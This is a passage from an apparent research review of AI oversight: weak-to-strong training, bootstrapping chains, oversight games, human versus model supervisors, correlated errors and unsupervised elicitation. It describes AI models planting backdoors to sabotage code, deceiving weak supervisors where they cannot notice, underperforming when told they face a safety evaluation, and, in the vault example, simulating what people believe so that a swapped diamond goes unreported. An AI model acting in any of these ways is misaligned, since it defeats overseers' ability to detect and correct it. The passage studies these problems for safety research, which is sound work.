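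A more doubtful assumption is that a model that loses the game can be trusted as the next overseer. These games don't train the overseen model or change what it is trying to do. Catching a backdoor shows that the model tried to sabotage the program, which is a reason to distrust the model. To continue the chain, someone would have to fix the model and then verify that the fix had worked.

Multiplying the chances also treats the games as independent. Models trained on similar data may share blind spots, so their failures would tend to occur together and a run of successes would be more likely than the formula implies. A model could also reuse a trick it had seen work on an earlier overseer, which would make success less likely. Each game is also a single contest, while an overseer of a real coding model would judge thousands of programs. An overseer that caught 99% of backdoors would still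 miss about ten in a thousand, and Engels and colleagues note that a failure rate below 1% could be disastrous in software that matters to national security.

### What happened when researchers trained a chain

Burns and colleagues tested the training version of this idea, called bootstrapping, in 2023. Chess was a natural task to try because PGR on it fell as the gap widened. The smallest model in each chain labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which trained on those labels and then labelled puzzles for the next. Each chain had two intermediate sizes between the smallest and largest models, which made three rounds of training.

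Bootstrapping through intermediate models kept accuracy rising as the student grew, whereas accuracy levelled off without them. The largest students gained most. In preliminary experiments, however, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling.

Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because PGR on those two tasks did not fall as the gap grew, so small steps had no particular advantage. But even a flat PGR predicts some gain from bootstrapping, because each new student has a higher ceiling. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, and correct labels would bring three successively larger models to 64%, 68% and 72%. If each student recovers a tenth of the gap between its supervisor's score and its own ceiling, direct training brings the largest model to 61.2%. Bootstrapping goes through 60.4% and 61.2% and ends at 62.2%, about one point higher.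 The reward-modelling experiment may have been too noisy to show such a gain. Or students may recover less from a supervisor that has itself learned from weak labels, perhaps because the errors that survive a round of training are those that are easy for models to copy.

Later tests of bootstrapping have also given mixed results. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo as an intermediate step between a weak model and GPT-4o mini, to pass on a style of answering without making the strong model less accurate. The extra step partly protected accuracy, but the weak model's answers still reduced it too much.

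*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) trained a strong student on two conflicting signals: a weak model's labels, which taught it to prefer harmless replies, and a second signal that pushed it towards either harmful replies or helpful ones. Among the cases that the student got right without the second signal but wrong with it, the study measured the share that the strong model knew and the weak model did not. A model counted as knowing a case if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer with at least 75% confidence. The share rose as the gap between the models widened, and it sometimes exceeded half for the weakest supervisor. Using an intermediate model reduced it somewhat.

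The paper calls this deception, but it could have a simpler explanation. Where the weak model is ignorant, its labels are often wrong or close to 50%, so they push the student less firmly towards harmlessness and the second signal outweighs them more easily. This could happen even if the student knew nothing about its supervisor. A stronger student also knows more that its supervisor doesn't, which automatically raises the share of failures in that area. For the one supervisor the researchers checked, however, the share grew faster than the area itself. Whatever the cause, the failures were concentrated where the supervisor was least able to notice them, and more so at wider gaps.

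The clearest result against bootstrapping is from Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*. They trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to solve maths problems by reinforcement learning. They then used each model to teach students of all five sizes by on-policy distillation, with the teacher's feedback as the reward. Whenever the student was larger than its teacher, its best score exceeded the teacher's.

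On maths, every chain peaked below what the same student achieved by learning directly from the smallest teacher, even though the intermediate teachers scored higher than the smallest one. This need not conflict with the chess result. Direct training on chess recovered almost nothing at wide gaps, so chains had much to improve, while direct distillation already worked well on maths. In addition, the smallest maths teacher had learned from an answer key, whereas each intermediate model had learned only from another model.

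The largest student still did worse when the gap was wider, peaking at 87.3% accuracy with a teacher of its own size and at 77.7% with the smallest. The smallest teachers also produced the clearest decline after the peak. Wherever accuracy fell, the reward from the teacher kept rising, so an overseer watching only the reward would have missed the decline. Gao and colleagues had measured the same overoptimization with reward models.

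### How far can anyone extend the curves?

The 14 models in the oversight games span 274 Arena points, so no overseer in those games faced a model 400 points stronger. Even if the 400-point gap were divided into small steps starting from the weakest model, the last step would reach 1503, which is 126 points above the strongest model tested. The figures in the table of games are therefore forecasts, and the forecast of near-certain failure at 1,000 points covers a gap almost four times the measured range.

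Extending the straight lines is risky because the researchers expect them to level off. Their three-stage model has an upper plateau, and data from the rising stage cannot show where it begins. Oversight will fail sooner than the lines predict if detection stops improving before deception does, and later if deception levels off first. The experiments ran between February and April 2025, and repeating the same games with newer models would show whether the lines have stayed straight so far.

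Some curves do predict well just outside the data. Bao and colleagues summarised their distillation results in a formula for the share of problems a student still gets wrong at its best:

student's error = 0.97 · S^(−0.30) · T^0.27 · (teacher's error)^0.95

*S* and *T* are the sizes of the student and teacher in billions of parameters, with *T* capped at *S*. Doubling the student's size cuts its remaining errors by about 19%. Doubling the teacher's size without improving its score raises them by about 21%, so a smaller teacher is better for a given score. When fitted only to the smaller students, the formula predicted the largest student's peak scores with a typical error of about 0.6 percentage points.

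That is a good prediction, but it extrapolates only a short way. The largest student was only twice the size of the next largest, and all the models came from one family and worked on one subject. The peak scores were also found by checking students against correct answers throughout training. Superhuman AI might differ from today's models in design and training as well as size, and a formula fitted within one family can't be used to predict the effect of those differences.

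The oversight games used a wider mix of models, but 11 of the 14 came from Google or Meta. Models from the same developer may share training data and tendencies, so these 14 provide less independent evidence than 14 unrelated models would.

### From Arena points to people

Extending the curves to people requires a scale that covers both people and superhuman AI, and Arena ratings have weaknesses for this purpose. A model's rating rises when voters like its replies, and Engels and colleagues suspect that some models in the counting game had high ratings for this reason rather than for greater intelligence. A single rating also can't show when one party is ahead on some tasks and behind on others.

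The ratings don't measure absolute quality either. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) computes ratings from about 1.8 million comparisons and counts a vote that both replies are bad as an ordinary tie, with half a win for each model. If voters could no longer tell which of two excellent answers was better, they would presumably vote for a tie or choose at random. The two models' ratings would then move closer together even if one model was far more capable, and the scale would shrink in the range that matters most for the forecast.

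Replacing human voters with a model does not obviously solve this. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) compared Elo ratings based on model judges with ratings based on people. The judges often put the models in the right order, which is mainly what someone choosing a chatbot needs. But they got the distances wrong by 27.5 to 63.4 points on average, depending on the judge. A forecast of oversight at a given gap depends on those distances, and an error of 60 points would be more than a fifth of the range in the oversight games.

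The scale also leaves out people, who vote in the Arena but have no ratings. Pretraining compute has the same drawback, because a person has no comparable figure.

In their debate study, Carro and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy on the topic before the debate instead of using a general scale. They kept the debater the same throughout, so any difference in the gap between conditions came from the judges. This method allows people and models to be compared on a particular subject, but it measures only the judge's side of the gap. The researchers did not score the debater's ability because defending a false claim takes persuasive skill as well as knowledge. The method also requires questions with known answers, so it cannot measure a system whose knowledge goes beyond what people can check.

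Without a common scale, nobody can say whether a given superhuman AI would be 400 or 4,000 points above its human overseers. In the worked example above, where the game favours the overseer, the best chain would succeed 58% of the time at a 400-point gap and about 0.4% at a 4,000-point gap.

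## How does a human overseer differ from a smaller model?

A person and a small model with the same test score can still be very different supervisors, because they may get different questions wrong. Most weak-to-strong experiments take both models from one family, so the small model is worse than the large one at nearly everything, and a single number, such as a difference in Elo points, describes the gap fairly well. The gap between a person and an AI has a more jagged profile, meaning that it varies from one ability to another and may favour the person in some.

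### The same score with different errors

Suppose a strong model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A small model gets 60 right, all among those 90. A person also gets 60 right, including 8 that the strong model got wrong.

| | Small model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the strong model is right (90 questions) | 60 | 52 |
| Right where the strong model is wrong (10 questions) | 0 | 8 |
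| Disagreements with the strong model | 30 | 46 |
| Best score from choosing between the two answers each time | 90 | 98 |

The small model disagrees with the strong one on 30 answers and is wrong every time. Anyone who used its answers to mark the strong model's work would therefore fail 30 correct answers and pass all ten errors.

The person could catch up to eight errors, but also objects to 38 correct answers. Always siding with the person would score 60, and always siding with the strong model would score 90. To reach 98, an overseer has to know which 8 of the 46 disagreements to settle in the person's favour. PGR does not reflect any of this, because both supervisors start from 60%.

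Real small models are slightly less redundant than this. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) compared different sizes of BERT, an early language model. The study used 50 trained versions of each size, because two copies of the same model could differ on about 8% of answers by chance. On one task, the largest size was 10 points more accurate overall than the smallest, but less accurate on at least 4% of the individual questions. Some of those questions had wrong or disputed labels, but others were labelled correctly. A small model from the same family can therefore catch some of a larger model's errors, so the zero in the table is a limiting case.

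### How jagged is the gap today?

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports scores on the same questions for people recruited online and for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The human answers are majority votes.

| Task | People | GPT-5-mini | Model's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting deception (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3% | 81.7% | −1.6 |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 12.5% | 19.3% | 6.8 |
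| Checking facts (FACTS Search) | 69.4% | 86.7% | 17.3 |
| Reading long stories (QuALITY) | 61.1% | 80.6% | 19.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3% | 68.2% | 23.9 |
| Mixed tasks (BIG-Bench) | 29.7% | 61.6% | 31.9 |

The model led by 19 points on average, but its lead ranged from nothing to 32 points. (People led on Hidden Agenda, but only by one question out of 60.) People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions. Since the model was wrong on about 31%, people could have corrected a little under three in ten of its errors, far fewer than the eight in ten in the worked example. When *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* combined the two sets of answers according to confidence, accuracy rose by only 0.4 points.

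Human strengths were more visible on tasks closer to oversight, such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and the Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the committee or Sonnet had it would have scored 78.0%.

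Nobody has a reliable way to know whether to use the human's answer or the AI's. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even with the best selection rule for each, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI alone. They had also chosen datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so people had more errors to correct than they would in most work.

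The strongest models are better at some tasks than others too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% when connected to the games through the foundation's Standard software harness, and 99.9% through another harness, the Provider Adapter.

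The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. Much of the weakness in the Standard result therefore seems to come from how the model keeps track of its earlier work, and better software largely removed that weakness.

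### Is the profile becoming smoother?

The gap on this benchmark is closing quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% on the same Standard harness. In the Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's announcement, called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, calls GPT-6 Astra impressive but says that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. He expects it to have many problems on open-ended real-world tasks and to perform best where answers can be verified. His view is compatible with Kamradt's. Developers can train directly on tasks that a program can score, so they will probably fix the weaknesses that benchmarks reveal before those that nobody can measure.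 Human judgement may keep its advantage longest on tasks where performance can't be measured, and researchers will also find it hardest to show the advantage there.

Even if an AI surpassed people in every area, they might still be right about some individual questions that it gets wrong, though fewer than if it were weaker than them in some areas. If the strong model in the example were right on 98 of the 100 questions, and the person were right on 60, including one of the model's two errors, they would disagree on 40 questions. The person would be right on only one of those, and it would be hard to pick out.

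Experiments with a uniformly weak supervisor therefore underestimate how well people would catch an AI's errors, though by less as the AI improves. But using an average gap can also overestimate how well people would oversee particular tasks. We would learn little from an experiment with a uniform 19-point gap about oversight of a task on which people trail the AI by 32 points.

### Measuring shared mistakes

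A researcher who wants to know how redundant a supervisor is needs a measure of how far two parties' mistakes overlap. Raw agreement won't do, because two accurate models agree often simply by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

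For each question, observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own stated probabilities. If *p* and *q* are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option, and every question has *m* options, then

chance agreement = p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(m − 1)

The first term covers both models being right, and the second covers both picking the same wrong option. A κ of zero means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and a positive κ means their mistakes overlap more than those of unrelated models.

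In the worked example, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 for both supervisors, assuming full confidence in every answer. The small model agrees with the strong one on 70 questions and the person agrees with it on 54, giving κ values of 0.29 and −0.10 respectively.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure. When two models both answered a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random.

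Some of this agreement comes from errors in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. But faulty answer keys cannot explain all of the agreement. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had 15 small models estimate quantities, flagged 5.5% of the answers in its key as possibly wrong. Removing them changed the average error per question by only about 5%.

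Overlapping mistakes also limit what a panel of supervisors can add. If *k* judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average φ of 0.39 among nine model judges, so the panel was worth 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the questions, where independent judges would almost never have been.

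People's errors may be more varied than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, nine people would provide about 3.5 independent votes. The model and human figures come from different studies, but Shi and colleagues compared model–model and human–model pairs on the same questions. Errors correlated at 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and at 0.41 between humans and models. A committee of people therefore adds more new information than a second model of similar accuracy.

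A correlation of 0.41 still leaves a lot of overlap, which is unsurprising because models learn from human writing. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in an everyday problem can make both people and models fail. For example, both correctly say what happens to soup in one situation but fail when the soup is on the table and the answer should be "colder". *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) also found that people and models make similar kinds of errors, although the order of the material affected people more.

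### What the student learns from a different supervisor

Differences between supervisor and student may also affect how much the student gains from training. Goel and colleagues paired four small supervisors with three larger students on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their initial answers were less similar to the supervisor's (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85).

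Part of that relationship comes from accuracy. The gain was measured from the student's score before training, so a supervisor that was much more accurate than the untrained student could produce a larger gain. Controlling for this difference in accuracy weakens the correlation to −0.35, which explains about 12% of the remaining variation. This is a partial answer to why results differ so much between tasks. The evidence is only correlational because nobody knows how to make a model's errors more distinctive without also changing what it can do.

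Their average scores also show how much a small model knows that its student does not:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after weak-to-strong training | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels (the ceiling) | 86.3% |
| Questions that the supervisor or the ceiling model got right | 89.2% |

The ceiling model got 13.7% of questions wrong, and the supervisors answered about a fifth of those correctly (2.9% of all questions). On that fifth, the students trained on weak labels were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude that the students had learned something from the supervisor that elicitation would not have given them. This is probably true in part, but Zhong and colleagues showed that two training runs of the same model also differ by chance, so some of the 42.2% may be luck.

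*Accuracy Is Not Value* turns to the choice between several weak supervisors. For students that learn in a simple, linear way, it shows that a supervisor's own error is a poor guide to its worth as a teacher. In the plainest case,

student's error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

where *A* is the error that the student would make even with correct labels. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures would arise if the supervisors' error consisted of one part of size 4 and another of size 1, and *A* were 2. A student that can represent only the small part ends at 3, and one that can represent only the large part ends at 6.

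An overseer can't always tell which situation applies from the supervisors' answers. The paper constructs two possible sets of correct answers that both fit everything visible without labels. A student trained by one supervisor does worse than that supervisor if the first set is correct, and better if the second is. The results are reversed for the other supervisor, so any rule that picks between the supervisors without correct labels can pick wrongly.

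A modest number of correct labels can settle the choice. The expected loss from weighting the supervisors badly is at most

v·d/n

where *n* is the number of correct labels, *v* measures the noise in them, and *d* counts the differences between supervisors that remain unresolved, which is never more than the number of supervisors minus one. With five supervisors and a *v* of 1, 400 correct labels would keep the expected loss to 0.01 or less. But a random sample of labels may miss rare cases, and nobody may be able to label the hard ones correctly.

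All the paper's experiments use synthetic data. In one of them, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. It is an open question whether real supervisors behave this way. If they do, a person and a small model that are each 60% accurate could produce very different students.

### What else separates people from small models?

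People are the source of the preferences that developers want an assistant to learn. In the reward-modelling experiments, a small supervisor model predicted other people's preferences, often wrongly. A person who says which of two jokes they find funnier cannot make that mistake, so the analogue underestimates human overseers on matters of taste and intention. People can still be wrong about facts, though, and someone who wants a safe program may prefer the unsafe one of two.

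People can also take their time and use tools, whereas the small model in a standard experiment labels each item in one go. This difference also makes the analogue too pessimistic, though perhaps only slightly. Shi and colleagues found that people were not consistently more accurate when they spent much more time. Similarly, 20 minutes of research had not helped Recchia and colleagues' participants beat the model.

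A strong model used as an assistant can remove the human advantage. Shi and colleagues gave some human committees three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short rationale for each. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the committees' accuracy was 20.6% with this assistance and 36.7% without it. On questions that Sonnet got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with assistance. A different method, in which Gemini split questions into parts, had a similar effect. Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not establish cause, but the pattern suggests that assistance can make a person's errors more like the model's. A small supervisor from the same family may then be a fair stand-in for the assisted person.

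Human overseers can also observe outcomes. A doctor can see whether a treatment worked and correct an earlier judgement, but weak labels stay fixed throughout a typical experiment. The analogue is therefore too pessimistic when results arrive soon and are easy to see, but not when a backdoor stays inactive until long after release or a failure is so serious that nobody can learn from it.

People slow down and lose concentration as they tire, and they cost money, whereas a small model can label its fifty-thousandth chess puzzle as reliably as its first. Shi and colleagues needed 416 people to collect 35,613 judgements. Experiments with small models therefore overestimate how many labels human overseers can provide and how consistent the quality will be.

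Experiments with small models as overseers may also underestimate the problem of systematic bias, which hiring more raters doesn't remove. Under the formula for effective votes, if the correlation between raters is φ, a panel of any size is worth at most 1/φ independent judges, or five if φ is 0.2. Small models share mistakes too, but a strong student may copy human prejudices more easily than those mistakes.

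### Supervisors that resemble people more closely

The easiest improvement would be to take the supervisor from a different model family, though this may not change much. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company were only 2 to 7 percentage points more likely to agree on a wrong answer than two from different companies, after allowing for accuracy and, in one dataset, for other shared features such as architecture. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, pairs from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than other pairs.

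Choosing a supervisor by its measured errors would be more reliable than choosing it by its developer. An experimenter, who has the correct answers, could look for a weak model that matches people's accuracy both overall and on the questions the strong model gets wrong. Such a supervisor could at least correct some of the strong model's errors, although its particular strengths might still differ from people's.

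A small model trained intensively in one subject might have a more jagged profile, ahead of the strong model in that subject and behind it elsewhere. Goel and colleagues' supervisors were a mild case, because fine-tuning had put them 4.1 points ahead of the untrained students on the tasks tested. A stronger version of the experiment would use a specialist that stays ahead in its subject even after the strong model has trained on correct labels. It would measure how much the strong model learns from the specialist without losing its own better answers in other subjects.

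*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by Jacob Steinhardt's organisation, Transluce, to train an AI overseer that specialises in another model, using the results of many experiments on that model. In one example, a program gives the model coding tasks with and without a notice saying that this is a safety evaluation, and compares the quality of the work. The overseer learns to predict which kinds of task produce a drop in quality when the notice is present. Running the program shows whether a prediction is correct, so no person has to judge it.

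Such an overseer could be worse at coding than the model it studies and still know more about when that model underperforms. People might hope to be in a similar position. Transluce's plan, published in July 2026, depends on someone being able to write the question as a test. In the example, another language model rates the quality of the work.

Children or other novices could supply labels that contain real human mistakes. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) assembled 3,202 multiple-choice questions from educational tests, which students answered correctly 60.5% of the time on average. The study compares models' wrong answers with the ones students most often choose. A researcher could also train a strong model on the students' answers, then use the answer key to see which misconceptions it had copied.

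This design would restore human errors but might lose human strengths. A strong model probably knows almost everything a pupil knows about school biology, so it would also correctly answer the questions that the pupil got right, just as the strong model in the worked example did with the small model's. The model may also have seen the questions during pretraining, along with explanations of the common mistakes. Pupils would contribute more on questions where they are the authority, such as which of two explanations they found easier to understand.

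## Are today's strong models easier to draw knowledge from than superhuman ones?

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their students' knowledge may have been easier to elicit than a superhuman model's would be, either of which would make today's results too optimistic. The first, imitation saliency, is that a superhuman model may be able to copy people's mistakes easily, whereas their students had trouble copying a small model's. The second, pretraining leakage, is that much of what their students knew had already appeared in the pretraining text, while a superhuman model may have worked out things that nobody has written down.

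### Copying people and copying small models

A model that learns to continue forum posts, reviews and exam answers has to learn what people tend to believe, including their usual errors. GPT-4's training on such text did not require it to predict which science questions a much smaller model would get wrong.

This may explain why the larger students in the 2023 experiments copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than the smaller ones did. The trend appeared without early stopping and also when Burns and colleagues compared the students' probabilities with the supervisors' labels, so it isn't an artefact of rounding answers to yes or no. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when the fine-tuning data are limited.

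If the trend continued, a superhuman student would copy almost none of its supervisor's mistakes, but the trend may not hold for human supervisors. Larger models predict human writing better, so they may also predict human raters' mistakes better, even though they copy fewer of a small model's mistakes. Experiments that use small models as supervisors cannot rule this out, and the tests with simulated errors described earlier suggest students gain less when their supervisor's mistakes are easier to copy.

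Imitation saliency also casts doubt on some negative results. Burns and colleagues tried several standard ways of restraining a student, such as penalising large weights or updating only a small part of the network, and found no significant improvement. They point out that their students were already bad at imitating the weak labels, so these techniques had little imitation to prevent. The techniques might help more with a student that could imitate its supervisor well.

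### What the model knows and what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the failure that imitation could lead to. In its example, an AI controls a vault that protects a diamond. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. A sequence that stops a thief looks good, but so does one that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake.

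To predict the video correctly, the model must in some sense represent the swap. The developers therefore train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can label its training examples only in situations that people understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would fit those labels:

- A direct translator converts the model's internal picture of events into human terms.
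- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that answer.

If every label is correct, the human simulator and the direct translator fit equally well, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce. Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 examples, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 980. The human simulator would report that the diamond is safe whenever a person would think so.

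Better labels help only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and label the result using their inside knowledge. A reporter that simulates the people watching would get some of these examples wrong. One that simulates a more thorough person, who checks for every trick people know, could still get them right, but it would miss a trick based on physics nobody understands. If AI assistants first taught people more physics, the same problem could recur with whatever they still had not learned.

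Changing the reward can fail too. One idea favours reporters whose answers vary with the model's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the video and the actions. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a human simulator could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the explanations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the state without reporting it.

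These worst-case arguments show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely that is. There is also some evidence that a model can imitate a mistaken person while still representing the correct answer internally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear classifiers reading the models' internal activations could still usually recover the correct answer, especially from the middle layers.

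An overseer might be able to read the truth in the same way. But the researchers had planted these errors in models that otherwise answered correctly, and they knew the right answers. With a superhuman model, a classifier trained on human labels might learn to detect what people believe rather than what is true.

### Knowledge that was never in the text

Pretraining leakage would be a problem even if the student never copied a human mistake. Suppose the pretraining text includes many discussions where someone asks why the sky is blue and gets a correct explanation. A model that learns to continue these discussions learns the explanation and learns to give it when asked. Weak labels then only have to indicate that the supervisor wants the informed reply.

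AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, learned to judge go positions by playing against itself. Its judgements were numbers that guided its moves, and it never saw a sentence explaining why a position was good. A superhuman AI might learn chemistry in a similar way, and use a fact to make correct predictions without connecting it to words. Labels would then have to help the AI connect the fact to words, as well as show it which answers the supervisor wants.

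Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning. A prompt works by making some continuation of the text likely, so it suits answers that the model already predicts are likely in text. With a few weakly labelled examples in the prompt, their largest student models did about as well as they did after plain fine-tuning on weak labels, or better. If they are right about leakage, such a prompt would be less effective with a superhuman model, but they did not test this.

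They did run one experiment without leakage, the AlexNet image test described earlier. Its two students had learned from unlabelled photographs by a method called DINO. The researchers left the students unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on their internal features, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs. The students' PGRs were 58% and 42%. The students had already learned to tell kinds of object apart without seeing their names, and imperfect labels were enough to teach the classifier which name went with which kind.

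The result is only partly reassuring, because people tend to photograph things they have names for. A vision model probably represents pictures of dogs similarly even without being given the label "dog", whereas cases that share an undiscovered chemical mechanism may have nothing so obvious in common. AlexNet's mistakes may also have been hard for the classifier to copy, so the test does not address imitation saliency.

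### Training without a supervisor's labels

If a strong model tends to copy its supervisor's mistakes, one response is to remove the supervisor's labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a dataset itself and then fine-tune it on those labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another and that contain few contradictions. It gives each set a score:

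U = α·P − I

*P* measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. It is the sum, over all examples, of the log probability the model assigns to an example's label when given all the other examples with their labels. *I* counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The weight α balances the two.

There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

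1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the conflicting pair and keep the one that scores best.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. Otherwise, keep it with a probability that is lower for larger drops in the score and falls as the search goes on.
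5. Return to step 2.

Step 4 lets the search escape a poor early set of labels. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately.

Consistency alone doesn't determine the right answers. For example, a model can consistently label "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" true and their reversals false, but the opposite labelling is also consistent. The model picks the first labelling because of what it already associates with the word "harmless". So people still influence the result through how they describe the task, and the description works only if the model interprets it as intended.

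Wen and colleagues compared Llama models fine-tuned on different labels:

| Task | Accuracy with reference labels | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% (labels from individual people) | 68.0% | 65.2% |
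| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% | 77.0% |

These results are strong, but some of the tasks are better evidence about superhuman models than others. For the choice between replies, the researchers defined the right answer as the majority vote of four people, so a model that perfectly simulated that majority would score 100%. The misconceptions task is harder for a model that simulates ordinary people, because they often believe the misconceptions, but many web pages correct them.

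The blog task is the most informative because people are bad at it. Five annotators averaged 60% on a sample of test questions, so the model was not simulating their guesses. However, people often mention their gender in what they write, so a model could learn from pretraining text how gender relates to writing style. The test therefore shows that a method can elicit more skill than the annotators had, but not that it can elicit a skill missing from human text. The blog posts may also have been in the pretraining data, which the researchers could not inspect.

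ICM has also worked in a more realistic setting. Wen and colleagues used it to label 5,000 pairs of replies with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on the labels, and then trained an assistant against that reward model. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with a reward model built from Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored both assistants, so faults that reward models share could have gone undetected. Simple memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the result, because the production data were private and not part of the pretraining data.

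ICM fails when the model has no ready concept that matches what people want. In one test, the researchers counted any poem that mentioned the sun as better than one that didn't, but told the model only to choose the better poem. ICM did no better than chance. Because the preference was arbitrary, no method could have found it without labels, but even a poor supervisor's labels could have helped reveal it.

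*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical account of why such methods work. In this account, coherence acts as a preference for simple explanations, meaning those to which the pretrained model assigns high probability. This preference keeps a flexible model from overfitting to a small number of labels. The paper considers a pretrained model the best available guide because it has learned from the largest available sample of data. But the model may assign low probability to true knowledge that is rare or absent in that sample, so the same preference could work against such knowledge.

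### When the most prominent concept is the wrong one

The sun test used a concept that the model had no reason to apply. A more dangerous case is when the model has the right concept but another is more prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using maths problems that each had one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version, they added a statement that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

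The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points, even though the character's opinion had nothing to do with the right answer. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers think the character's opinion is more prominent inside the model. If so, the methods are vulnerable to something close to the human simulator problem, because they can detect what somebody believes instead of what is true.

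The researchers found the same problem with political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The exceptions combined many directions found in the model's activations.

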